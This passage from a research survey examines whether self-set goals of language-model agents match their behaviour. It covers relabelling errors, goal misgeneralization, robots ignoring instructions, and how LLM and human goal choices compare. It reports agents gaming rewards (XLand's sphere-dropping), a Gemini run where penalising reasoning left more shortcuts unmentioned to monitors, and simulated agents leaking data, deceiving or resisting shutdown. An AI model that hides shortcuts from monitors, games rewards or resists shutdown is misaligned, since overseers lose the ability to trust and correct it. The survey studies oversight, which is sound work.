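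Other projects have found related faults in self-written tasks:

- *Questioning the Questions* (2026) identifies invalid questions as one reason that this kind of training collapses. It also uses a frozen model to detect repeated questions.
- *R-Diverse* (2026) measures repetition both within a round of training and between rounds.
- *G-Zero* (2026) penalises long hints and duplicate questions, because a model rewarded for changing another model's answers might learn to be wordy or repetitive.

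None of these measures would detect an agent that used "punk" to mean "child" in short, varied and valid questions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) follows agents over more than 100,000 tokens, but it measures whether their behaviour departs from a goal someone gave them, not whether the words of the goal change meaning.

The older experiments apply most directly to an agent whose goal generator and policy learn together from a reward for something other than doing what the goal says. They used much smaller networks with weaker language abilities, so their numerical results probably don't apply to current models. The reasoning studies use newer models, but reasoning is less comparable to a goal because a model can ramble before answering without another component having to interpret the text, whereas a policy has to act on its goal.

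Researchers could adapt Jacob and colleagues' method of swapping partners to test goal language. They would save a copy of the policy early in a run, give it goals written much later, and compare its behavior with the current policy's. If the early copy can plant both carrots and wheat but, given the same goal, plants carrots where the current policy plants wheat, the words have probably changed meaning.

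## Experiments on whether a stated goal matches what the agent does

An agent may not pursue its stated goal, even if every word of the goal keeps its ordinary meaning. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that agents built around a language model are easier to align than other AI. People can give such an agent its goals in ordinary language, and the agent stores them in readable form. A person who knows the agent's goals and beliefs can then predict its actions much as they would predict another person's. The paper claims that this helps with rewards that don't capture what the designer wants, policies that learn the wrong goal, and networks that nobody can interpret.

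Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the argument doesn't require agents to have real beliefs or desires. It does require the written goal to drive the behaviour. If "tidy the kitchen" is in an agent's notes but has little effect on its actions, reading the notes won't help a supervisor. This premise is plausible for Voyager, because GPT-4 reads the task each time it writes a program. It is less plausible for an agent that trains its own policy, because the policy learns what goal descriptions mean from the agent's records of success.

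Suppose the log of a kitchen agent records a success at "slice the potato". There are at least three ways this could mislead a supervisor:

- The agent tried to slice the potato and failed, but the achievement test passed the attempt.
- The agent was trying to do something else and only fried the potato, but hindsight relabelling recorded the attempt as slicing it.
- The agent really did slice the potato, but its policy learned to slice whatever is on the counter.

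Someone watching the attempts could notice a faulty test or a wrong label, but not a policy that had learned the wrong thing, because the log would stay correct until the potato was in a different place.

### LMA3's kitchen

Colas and colleagues tested LMA3, their goal-setting agent, in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. Each attempt lasted 25 steps. The game has 143 possible actions, of which about 30 to 50 are available at any one time. The agent's language model, ChatGPT, had three jobs:

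- As the relabeller, it read each finished attempt and listed up to ten goals that the agent had achieved, whatever it had been trying to do, with the step at which it achieved each one.
- As the reward model, it decided whether the agent had achieved its intended goal, and double-checked the relabeller's list.
- As the goal generator, it read the previous attempt and up to 60 goals the agent had already reached, then proposed a new goal and split it into two to four of those. It started work after 4,000 attempts. Until then, the agent mostly picked at random from goals that the relabeller had found.

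The policy was deliberately simple. For each goal description, the agent stored the sequence of actions that had achieved the goal and replaced it only when it found a shorter one. This worked because the kitchen was identical at the start of every attempt.

LMA3 collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions in 10,000 attempts. Colas and colleagues also wrote 69 goals themselves, such as frying a green apple, and used ordinary code to check whether each was achieved. When they searched the agent's memory with this code, they found action sequences that achieved 98% of these goals.

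Human judges rated 56 of 100 attempts as successes and 44 as failures. The reward model rejected 9% of the successes and accepted 9% of the failures. The second figure comes from about four mistakes, so the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 21%.

Colas and colleagues gave no accuracy figure for the relabeller, but they found that it sometimes left out goals the agent had reached. These omissions waste useful experience but add nothing false to the record. A worked example in the relabeller's prompt shows how a false record could arise. A player picks up a potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85, but the example's answer puts the slicing at step 84. LMA3 stores the actions up to the step that the relabeller gives, so with the same mistake it would save a sequence that ends with the potato whole. The reward model might still accept the label, since the player does slice the potato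 by the end of the attempt. The agent would then keep the faulty sequence and discard the correct one, because the faulty one is one action shorter.

They gave no accuracy figure for the goal generator either. A proposed goal can't be true or false, but completing its subgoals may not achieve it. In one published example, the goal is to serve a meal of roasted potato and fried apple, but the subgoals cover slicing, dicing and cooking, not serving. The generator's goals were also not very varied, because all of them involved preparing a recipe.

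### How a fairly accurate test can produce an inaccurate record

An agent that keeps trying new goals will fail often, so even a small error rate in its achievement test matters. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts at difficult goals and succeeds 100 times. The test passes 90 of the 100 successes and wrongly passes 45 of the 900 failures, an error rate of 5%. The agent then records 135 successes, a third of which are false.

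In general, if s is the share of attempts that succeed, c is the share of successes that the test passes and f is the share of failures that it passes, then the false share of the recorded successes is

f(1 − s) / [cs + f(1 − s)].

The table applies this to LMA3's measured rates, with c at 91% and f at 9%.

| Attempts that really succeed | True successes recorded per 1,000 attempts | False successes recorded | False share of the record |
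|---|---|---|---|
| 56%, as in the human-checked sample | 510 | 40 | 7% |
| 10% | 91 | 81 | 47% |
| 1% | 9 | 89 | 91% |

A developer who checked the test only on goals the agent had nearly mastered would think the overall record was much better than it is.

Whether the errors are random also matters. If a test passes 9% of failures at random, an impossible goal will show a steady success rate of 9%. Its learning progress will be about zero, so an agent guided by learning progress will rarely practise it. But if a particular behaviour always passes the test without achieving the goal, the agent can learn that behaviour. The goal's apparent success rate will then climb from 9% towards 100%, and the high learning progress will lead the agent to practise the impossible goal even more.

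A second test can catch most false successes if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example with 135 recorded successes, if each attempt had to pass two independent tests, each as accurate as the original, the agent would record 81 true successes and only about 2 false ones. LMA3 had a version of this, because the reward model checked the relabeller's list, but ChatGPT did both jobs and would probably have repeated some of its own mistakes. The same problem arises when an agent audits its own record, as one of the Eko agents did. People could instead check a random sample of the recorded successes. If they checked 30 of the 135, they would find about ten false ones.

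### When the policy learns a different goal

Accurate records don't guarantee that a policy has learned the goal they describe. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) studies agents that do well in training and then competently pursue the wrong goal in a slightly different environment. The researchers used Procgen, a collection of video games that generate new levels so that agents can't memorise them. In one game, the agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end.

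*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) gives the conditions for goal misgeneralization. Either the training environment isn't varied enough, or something else correlates with the intended goal during training but not later. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes the problem from ordinary incompetence and notes that some improvements can make it worse. An agent that gets better at predicting the results of its actions also gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

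Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training could help. But in the grid worlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained on randomly drawn levels still learned the wrong goal. Training that concentrated on levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward, was more robust, though it didn't always find the ideal policy. In the coin game, an agent that always runs to the end has no regret on ordinary levels but high regret on a rare level where the coin is elsewhere, so this method would give it more practice on the rare level. An autotelic agent could choose its practice in a similar way if its achievement test detected the missed coin.

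### Robots that don't follow their instructions

The agents in those games had no written goals. More recent experiments test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Many of these experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which leading models succeed more than 90% of the time.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced a robot's instruction to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket with meaningless text such as "xxx". The robot made nearly the same movements and still reached for the bottle. When they took the bottle away and kept the original instruction, the robot closed its gripper on empty air.

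Training data can explain much of this. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained without instructions with one trained with them. On 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, the success rate was 44.6% without instructions and 47.8% with them. On the part of LIBERO where the same scene could go with several tasks, it was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them.

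Lian and colleagues express the cause as an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

ℓ is the instruction, a is the action and v is the camera image. The left side is how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other once the scene is known, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the scene. If a scene with a bottle always comes with "pick up the bottle", there is no uncertainty, and the model can do perfectly well in training without using the instruction. If eight instructions are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits, and a model that doesn't use the instruction will usually do the wrong task.

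In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave robots new but achievable instructions in familiar scenes. The best of the three models in their main comparison, π0.5, touched the object named in the instruction in 30.8% of attempts and completed the requested task in 13.2%. In 60.9%, it completed the task it had learned for that scene. In most attempts, a supervisor who read only the instructions would therefore have been wrong about what the robot did, even though it was usually doing something sensible.

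Removing the object that the robots had learned to pick up in each scene raised the average success rate on one group of new instructions from 20% to 40%. Many of the failures therefore came from the robots' tendency to do the familiar task, not from a lack of skill.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that robots can go wrong in two ways, and used two tests to tell these failures apart. One test moved the requested object, and the other kept the scene the same but asked for a different object. The table shows what each test would reveal about a robot that had learned to fetch a potato from the counter in one scene and an apple from a shelf in another. The first scene also contains an apple, which is on a table.

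| What guides the arm | Potato moved to the sink, same instruction | Original scene, instruction now names the apple |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Counter | Counter |
| A place remembered from the words | Counter | Shelf |
| The words and the current image | Sink | Table |

Three of the six models acted on the scene rather than the instruction. The other three, π0.5 and two related models, did respond to the instruction, but usually by going to where the newly requested object had been during training.

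π0.5 could also locate the object and still go to the wrong place. When Zhang and colleagues moved an object, the part of the network that processed its name focused on the new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. They then blocked parts of the network in 200 attempts with moved objects. Without any blocking, the arm reached the object 29 times. It never did so when they stopped the instruction from influencing how the network processed the images. When they instead blocked the direct route from the instruction to the arm's movements, it reached the object 64 times.

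A supervisor who saw inside π0.5 that it had found the right object could therefore still make the wrong prediction. Zhang and colleagues used their finding to strengthen the route through the images and cancel the direct route. Without further training, this raised the success rate with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% on one set of tasks.

All these robots learned mainly by copying demonstrations, and people wrote their instructions. Autotelic agents may have an advantage because they often practise many goals in the same place. LMA3's kitchen always looked the same at the start, so the agent could not have worked out its goal from the scene. But if the goal generator bases its proposals on the current situation, the agent can again learn to rely on the scene instead of the stated goal. If an agent always proposes making a stone pickaxe when it has stone, a policy trained on those attempts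 could learn to make one whenever it sees stone, even when given a different goal.

### Penalising what a model writes

Developers might try to fix a mismatch by penalising an agent when its text reveals bad behaviour, but this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

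Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to 46. The number mentioned openly would have fallen from about 89 to 80, so someone who monitored only what the model said would have thought it was improving.

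In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and Google did not use it to build a released model, so the exact numbers may not apply to other systems. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

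The text in this case was reasoning, but penalising the wording of goals could also teach a generator to disguise them, as a badly scored veto might. The generator might write "slice the potato", for example, while the policy keeps fooling the test. Penalising the behaviour itself would be safer, but developers would need to detect it without relying on the agent's own description.

### Changing the words and watching the behaviour

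The robot experiments suggest a direct test for agents that write their own goals. After the generator proposes a goal, a researcher replaces it with another that is achievable in the same situation, then watches what the policy does. Suppose an agent slices the potato in 80% of attempts when that is its goal. If it still slices the potato in 70% of attempts when its goal is to slice the apple, changing the goal lowers the rate by only 10 percentage points. If it does so in 5% of attempts, the change lowers the rate by 75 points. People or ordinary code should judge the outcome, since the goal's wording might influence the agent's own achievement test.

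To show that an agent follows its stated goal, an experiment must check that changing the words changes the behavior in the right way. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered instructions in five ways and measured the effects inside π0.5 and another robot model, GR00T N1.7. Both reacted strongly when "left" became "right" or when the instruction was blank, but comparatively little when it named an object that wasn't there. The predicted movements were compared only with those for the original instruction, so the results show that the words had an effect, but not that the models used them correctly. A robot told to go right instead of left might move less accurately without going right.

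Before replacing an agent's stated goal with a new one, researchers should decide what the agent ought to do under the new wording. They should also repeat the test with the relevant objects moved, because an agent that goes to a remembered place for each word could pass as long as everything stays where it was in training. Choosing replacement goals from the agent's own past successes would make it less likely to fail only because it lacks the skill, though people would first have to check that those successes were real.

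Such pairs can also be useful for training. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) keeps the scene fixed, changes the instruction and trains the policy to respond to the change. Often there are no demonstrations for the new combination of scene and instruction, so the method uses demonstrations of the required skill from elsewhere. An autotelic agent could instead try the new goal itself. Developers would need to keep some pairs out of training, because the agent might learn the right responses to the training pairs and still ignore the instruction in other situations.

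## Comparisons between goals chosen by language models and by people

An agent could follow its goals exactly and still choose goals that no person would. Designers who use a language model to generate goals often expect it to choose well because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. People write about what they want, what bores them and what they think is wrong, so a model that can predict their writing may have learned which goals are worth pursuing.

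This argument combines three claims:

- People can understand the goals.
- The goals resemble those that people would choose in the same situation.
- People would approve of an agent pursuing them.

Evidence that people understand a goal, would choose it themselves, or would approve of it may be only weak evidence for the other two claims. "Delete the backups" is easy to understand, but few people would approve of it. Few people would choose to sort 10,000 photographs by date, but many would be glad if an agent did it. And people sometimes cheat at games, but they wouldn't approve of an agent that did the same.

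### ELLM and OMNI

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) made an early version of the argument in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, which introduced a method called ELLM. They were responding to a weakness of agents that seek novelty, such as a household robot that could rearrange the furniture in new ways forever without learning anything useful. They wanted goals that were varied, possible in the current situation and sensible, such as chopping down a tree rather than drinking one.

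ELLM was tested in Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. At each step, a program described the agent's situation in words and Codex, an OpenAI language model, suggested goals. Another model compared the suggestions with a description of what the agent had just done, and the agent earned a reward if one of them was similar enough. Repeating a goal within the same attempt earned nothing.

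Of the goals Codex suggested, 64.9% were sensible, suited to the situation and possible. Another 16.4% went against common sense, 13.6% didn't fit the situation, and 5.0% were impossible under the game's rules. Most of the impossible goals, such as building a house, would have been reasonable elsewhere. Among the goals that earned rewards, the share that went against common sense was higher, at 32.4%. ELLM still unlocked about six of the game's achievements per attempt, while methods that pursued novelty alone unlocked fewer than three and an agent rewarded only for valid goals unlocked about nine.

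Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, and Du and colleagues point out that such a gap can permanently stop an agent from learning an important skill. A supervisor reading the proposed goals would probably notice a silly goal more easily than a missing one.

Du and colleagues' second test came closer to a comparison with people. A simulated robot had to tidy a room, and crowdworkers' answers determined where each object belonged. A language model judged every possible placement. Across four rooms, it rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places but accepted only 50% to 88% of the right ones. Some of its mistakes were defensible, such as putting a vase on the living-room table. The model and the crowdworkers therefore agreed moderately about where objects belong, but nobody asked the crowdworkers which objects they would choose to tidy.

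In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) made the stronger claim that language models have already learned what people find interesting. Learning progress alone doesn't distinguish worthwhile goals from trivial variations, so an agent guided by it might learn to collect two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI still samples goals by learning progress, but it uses a language model to identify the boring ones and multiplies their sampling weights by 0.001.

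Suppose 15 interesting goals and 90 boring ones all have the same learning progress. The boring goals would take up 86% of the agent's practice without the language model and 0.6% with it. Here a model does the reweighting instead of a person, and it nearly excludes the boring goals.

In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 numerical variations and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. OMNI learned 82 tasks, compared with 55 for learning progress alone and 4 for random choice. It learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, while learning progress alone learned 9 and random choice learned 3. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed the tasks, and OMNI learned 13. Agents given randomly generated tasks learned 2 with learning progress and none without it.

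These results show that filtering goals with a language model can help an agent learn. They are weaker evidence that the model shares people's interests, because the researchers decided which Crafter tasks were interesting and put examples of such choices in the model's prompt. A model can also classify collecting seven pieces of wood as much like collecting six without having human tastes. A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also uses a model to compare each new task with similar ones in its archive.

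Zhang and colleagues expected the filter to become less reliable if developers trained a goal generator to satisfy it, because the generator would find goals that the filter wrongly rated as interesting. They suggested updating the filter with people's ratings.

Most of the goals in ELLM and OMNI were short English phrases, which supports the claim that people can understand them. Neither project recorded what people would choose for themselves.

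### Free choice among potions

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the goals that people and language models choose in a game. A player repeatedly chooses one of six potions to brew, then picks ingredients in order. Each potion has one fixed recipe of two or four ingredients, which the player has to discover by trial and error. After a short practice, players had 144 free choices and then a test on every recipe. The human players didn't know there would be a test and earned nothing extra for learning, so their efforts to learn were largely self-motivated.

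The researchers compared 175 people, who played a graphical version, with five language models, which each played a text version 50 times. One of the models, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments to make it behave more like people.

They measured the variety of each player's choices by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the share of choices that went to potion i. Entropy is 0 for a player who always chooses the same potion, 0.69 for one who splits their choices equally between two, and 1.79 for one who chooses all six equally often.

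| Average | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal entropy | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Chose the same potion as last time | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Correct recipe during free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct recipe in the test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |

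GPT-5 usually found one recipe that worked and kept using it. It therefore did very well during free choice but badly in the test, where a player who knew only one of the six recipes would score 17%. People did worse than GPT-5 at first because they kept trying potions they hadn't mastered, but they learned far more.

Molinaro and colleagues describe the pattern in GPT-5 and Qwen as a sign of reward hacking. That seems too strong, because the models' instructions included the rules but no request to learn every recipe. GPT-5 didn't try to learn the other recipes, although many people did, but it broke no rule by repeating a success.

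The averages can also make a model look more human than it was. On average, Claude chose easy potions about as often as people did, but the potion it chose most often was the first on the list in every run. It chose almost all easy potions in some runs and almost all hard ones in others, apparently depending on the order of the list.

Gemini was a partial exception. It repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did, and it tended to work through the potions in regular cycles. But its choices were somewhat less varied than people's, and its runs were much more alike. Its test scores had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with 32 for people. On all measures combined, every model's runs, including Gemini's, differed more from the most similar person than people typically differed from one another.

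Asking the models to reason before each choice did little to make their choices more like people's. GPT-5 became even more repetitive, choosing the same potion 98% of the time. Qwen's entropy rose from 0.20 to 0.73 and its test score doubled to 38%, but both remained well below the human averages. Gemini became less repetitive than people, repeating its last choice only 30% of the time. Telling the models to act as students taking part for course credit hardly changed how GPT-5 or Qwen behaved, but led Gemini to cycle through the potions about ten times per run, compared with an average of two for people.

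The conclusions also held when the researchers renamed the potions as acrobatic moves or gave them nonsense names. GPT-5.4, a newer model that played through a web page much like the one people had used, still repeated its last choice 84% of the time.

This is good evidence against the claim that models choose goals as people do, at least for these models and this kind of choice. The experiment doesn't test whether people would approve of the models' choices, because all the potions were harmless. It also gives a model little chance to use what it has learned from human writing, which doesn't explain why the yellow potion is a better goal than the green one. A model that chooses differently from people here could still suggest sensible goals in a familiar setting such as a kitchen.

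The result matters most for agents that rely on a language model's own tendencies to decide when to change goals. Voyager's prompt included an instruction to seek diverse discoveries and a list of completed tasks, which would discourage GPT-4 from repeating itself. In OMNI, the agent practises a goal less when it always succeeds, because it is making no learning progress. The variety of goals in these systems may come more from the prompt and the learning-progress measure than from any human-like curiosity in the model.

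### Ways to pass the time

Everyday activities give a model more chance to draw on human writing. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 176 people to imagine being in a room with 25 or 32 household items and to invent activities to pass the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the same exercise, sometimes with only the instructions and sometimes also with one participant's psychological profile, which included their values and style of thinking.

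| Share of activities | People | GPT-4o, instructions only | GPT-4o with a person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation or household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| For more than one player, when another person was in the room | 58% | 29% | 24% |

When GPT-4o was given people's profiles, 74% of its activities were mental or artistic. It also didn't choose like the people described. People who valued change over tradition tended to invent activities that others rated as more novel and more fun, but GPT-4o didn't show this pattern when given their profiles.

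Another 75 people rated the activities without knowing who or what had written them. They found GPT-4o's activities more novel and, by a smaller margin, more fun. The comparison may have favoured the model slightly, because it used only GPT-4o's first idea for each profile but all 575 human ideas, including people's third and fourth attempts.

GPT-4o's activities differed from people's, but raters found them at least as appealing. Lu and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may push models towards entertaining ideas and away from mundane ones such as resting or cleaning, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a household agent might propose composing a song when the dishes need washing.

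Finding an activity fun is also a narrow kind of approval. The raters judged written descriptions and didn't say whether they would want an agent to carry out the activities. The study covers only one model, GPT-4o, which had to imagine a physical room. Having to imagine the room may partly explain why it favoured activities that happen mostly in the mind.

### Which mathematics problems are interesting

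OMNI relies on a model to judge goals as well as suggest them. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of judgment by asking 63 people and 12 language models to rate the interestingness of problems taken or adapted from school mathematics competitions.

R², the share of the variation in people's average ratings that a model's average ratings accounted for, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across the models. The corresponding figure for two halves of the human group was 0.72. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did, although these figures are rough because they are based on only 18 problems.

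The models were worse at capturing how much people disagree. If half of a group rates a problem 20 out of 100 and the other half rates it 80, a model that always answers 50 matches the average but is 30 points away from every person's rating. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, a model's ratings would have to move to match the distribution of human ratings. This distance was 12.4 to 21.9 points for single models and 9.1 points for the best combination of four models, compared with 9.5 points between two halves of the human group. An agent that drew on several models might therefore represent a range of human interests better than an agent that used one.

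The models' ratings also seemed to have a different basis from people's. Difficulty ratings explained about half of the variation in a typical person's interest ratings, but at least 90% of it for the reasoning models. This suggests that a goal generator built on one of these models might rate hard problems as interesting just because they are hard. In a separate survey, 48 competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad rated how much various factors, such as a simple and elegant statement, make a problem interesting. Their answers covered the whole scale, while most models gave only one or two different answers per factor in 50 tries.

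Three of the models also wrote their own problems. Some of the problems had contradictory information or no correct answer, so a readable goal can still make no sense as a whole. After the researchers removed these by hand, people gave the rest average scores of 59 to 63 out of 100, depending on the model. The same people didn't rate human-written problems for comparison.

The models were much worse at predicting people's ratings of these new problems. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the ratings, which could easily have arisen by chance. That is an R² of about 0.11, compared with 0.78 for the best model on human-written problems. This is a serious limitation for designs like OMNI's kitchen agent, where the goals come from a language model.

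### Harmful choices without a harmful instruction

An interesting goal can still be harmful, or an agent can pursue it in a harmful way. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models as agents in simulated workplaces. Each agent had a role, a set of tools, and a record of recent events and messages. Nobody asked it to do anything wrong, and it always had an acceptable way to handle the situation, but it also had a tempting alternative. In one example, a hospital's AI system is summarising patient records too slowly while ambulances keep arriving. It could speed up the work by sending the records to an outside service, but this would breach the patients' privacy.

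On average, the agents took the risky action in 20.9% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 10.7% for Claude 4.5 to 25.6% for a small Qwen model. They varied much more with the type of harm:

- disclosing sensitive data: 41.5%
- deception: 37.0%
- blackmail: 0.3%

The agents also took the risky action more often when it was a shortcut (26.0%) than when it would help them resist being shut down (15.8%).

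These figures don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because a language model wrote the scenarios and each one had to contain a temptation. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the results, though people who checked 60 cases agreed with it 95% of the time on whether the agent had taken the risky action.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' own values. They read 20 failures and found that in 16 the agent recognised a conflict, then put something like efficiency ahead of safety. A careless agent might behave in much the same way, so the results are stronger evidence of the agents' behaviour than of their values.

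The agents didn't choose their overall jobs, so this tests how they choose means and subgoals. The result still counts against the claim that people would approve of whatever a model trained on human writing decides to do. It also shows that a model can know what people approve of without acting accordingly. When the researchers spelled out the risky action and asked GPT-4.1 whether it was ethical, the model endorsed it in only 3.25% of cases, but as an agent it took that action in 20%.

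A separate model that reviews proposed goals might therefore catch some risky ones before the agent pursues them, but it would have to recognise the risk without anyone pointing it out. Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content, reviewed 400 records of GPT-4.1's behaviour and flagged only one of the 80 that contained a risky action.

Instructions had modest effects too. Asking GPT-4.1 to avoid anything legally or ethically questionable lowered its rate of risky actions from 20% to 17%. With that instruction, it behaved better in about 8% of scenarios but worse in another 5%. Describing the model as risk-tolerant raised the rate to 25.75%, compared with 17% when it was described as risk-averse.

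### Whether goals should be human-like

All the models in these studies are older than today's leading ones, so the exact figures may no longer apply. Gemini's results suggest that a model can come fairly close to human patterns of choice without being specifically trained to, but GPT-5.4's suggest that newer models don't automatically do so.

It is also unclear how much developers should want this resemblance. In a second experiment by Molinaro and colleagues, players filled fishing nets with one kind of sea animal at a time and lost their progress if they switched to another. People tended to stick with a choice well after switching had become the better option. Gemini and Qwen had a similar bias, GPT-5's was stronger, and Claude almost never switched. A more human-like GPT-5 would have played this game better, but one that switched at the right time would have done better still. Molinaro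 and colleagues note that matching human goal selection isn't always desirable.

Human writing also describes revenge, fraud and the pursuit of power, so a model could learn from it to choose goals that are dangerous because they resemble people's. An agent may be able to pursue such a goal faster than a person could. A bad preference might also appear in nearly every copy of the agent, because runs of the same model varied little in the potion game.

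One clear safety benefit of an agent resembling people is that they can use their own experience to predict what it will choose next. Most people would move on after mastering a potion, but someone who expected GPT-5 to do so would usually have been wrong. However, a supervisor can also learn to predict an agent that behaves differently from people, and GPT-5's habit of repeating itself was easy to spot.

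Approval matters more, and the best test of it is to show people the goals an agent proposes and ask whether they would allow them. Answers may well differ between people, as they did for mathematics problems, so evaluators should report strong objections as well as the average. If nine people rate a goal 90 out of 100 and the tenth, whose private records the agent would have to read, rates it 0, the average is still 81.

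## Systems with a fixed goal grammar and systems without one

People can more easily review which goals they would allow when there are only a few. A designer can limit the number by giving the agent a goal grammar, a fixed set of rules for composing goal descriptions. For example, if every goal consists of a verb, a colour and an object, such as "grasp red cup", then 3 verbs, 4 colours and 10 objects give 120 goals. At one minute per goal, a person can review them all in two hours, before the agent starts acting.

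Nobody could read every possible goal of an agent that writes its goals freely. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 5,000¹⁰, or about 10³⁷, different ten-word strings. Nearly all are nonsense, but if only one in 10²⁰ made sense, about 10¹⁷ goals would remain.

An overseer who can't list the agent's goals may still be able to use a program to reject goals that break a rule or to test whether the agent has achieved a goal. Without such a program, a person or another model has to read and judge each goal.

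### Template grammars

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes IMAGINE, an agent that starts with no goals. It controls a hand in a two-dimensional world where each scene contains three objects, such as dogs, cacti or sofas. The hand can move, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. After each attempt, a program acting as a caregiver describes what happened in sentences such as "grasp red cat", and the agent adds these to its goals.

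The grammar has three verbs (go, grasp and grow) and covers 256 achievable goals, of which the caregiver mentions only 192. The agent invents others by swapping words. Once it has heard both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". After the agent has heard every sentence the caregiver uses, this rule produces 136 new ones, all of which Colas and colleagues list. Only 56 are achievable. The rest are either ungrammatical, such as "go bottom top", or impossible, such as "grow red lamp".

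Agents that invented goals averaged a 76% success rate on goals the caregiver never mentioned, compared with 51% for agents that didn't invent any. They also learned to grow plants, which need water. The caregiver had only described growing animals, which accept food or water, so the agents at first brought plants food about half the time. With practice they brought water more often.

*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) points out that IMAGINE can form goals its caregiver never mentioned, although its sentences follow simple patterns. An overseer could have predicted these goals by applying the swapping rule to the caregiver's sentences, and could have rejected any that seemed unwise. It would have been harder to find out what the agent counted as achieving a goal, because it tests for achievement with a neural network trained on the caregiver's descriptions.

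A grammar can also produce far too many goals to list. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a large collection of three-dimensional game worlds. Its goals are built from a set of about 200 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the player is holding a yellow sphere. Up to three conditions joined by "and" make an option, and up to three options joined by "or" make a goal. This gives more than 10¹⁸ goals, and more than 10³⁷ games for two players who each have a goal. The training process chose the goals, so the agents did not set their own.

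There are about as many of these games as there are ten-word strings, but XLand's goals are much easier to check. The simulator records where everything is, so a program can determine at any moment whether a player has met a goal. An overseer could also review the 200 conditions instead of the goals and have a program reject any goal that includes a banned condition.

This wouldn't catch a harmful goal made of harmless parts. A kitchen agent might have one condition for the kettle being switched on and another for it being empty, and only the combination would ruin the kettle. With 200 conditions there are 19,900 pairs, which one person could review in about 330 hours at a minute each. The same conditions form about 1.3 million sets of three, which would take more than ten years of full-time work at the same rate.

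The final XLand agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, including every task that a person could solve. It could also play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never seen in training. A fixed grammar therefore doesn't have to limit an agent to a few skills.

However, an exact goal doesn't determine how the agent achieves it. In one task, the agent earned a reward whenever a purple sphere was neither touching the red floor nor in the agent's grip. The sphere started at the top of a slope, and the agent was meant to stop it from rolling down. An earlier version of the agent kept lifting the sphere and dropping it, collecting rewards while it was in the air. The final version threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body. An overseer who approved the goal would have approved both methods.

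The agents also learned to tag players who were holding objects the agents needed. Tagging removed those players from the world for three seconds. A goal of holding a yellow sphere includes nothing about other players, so an overseer couldn't have discovered this behavior by checking the goal.

### Goals as programs in a small language

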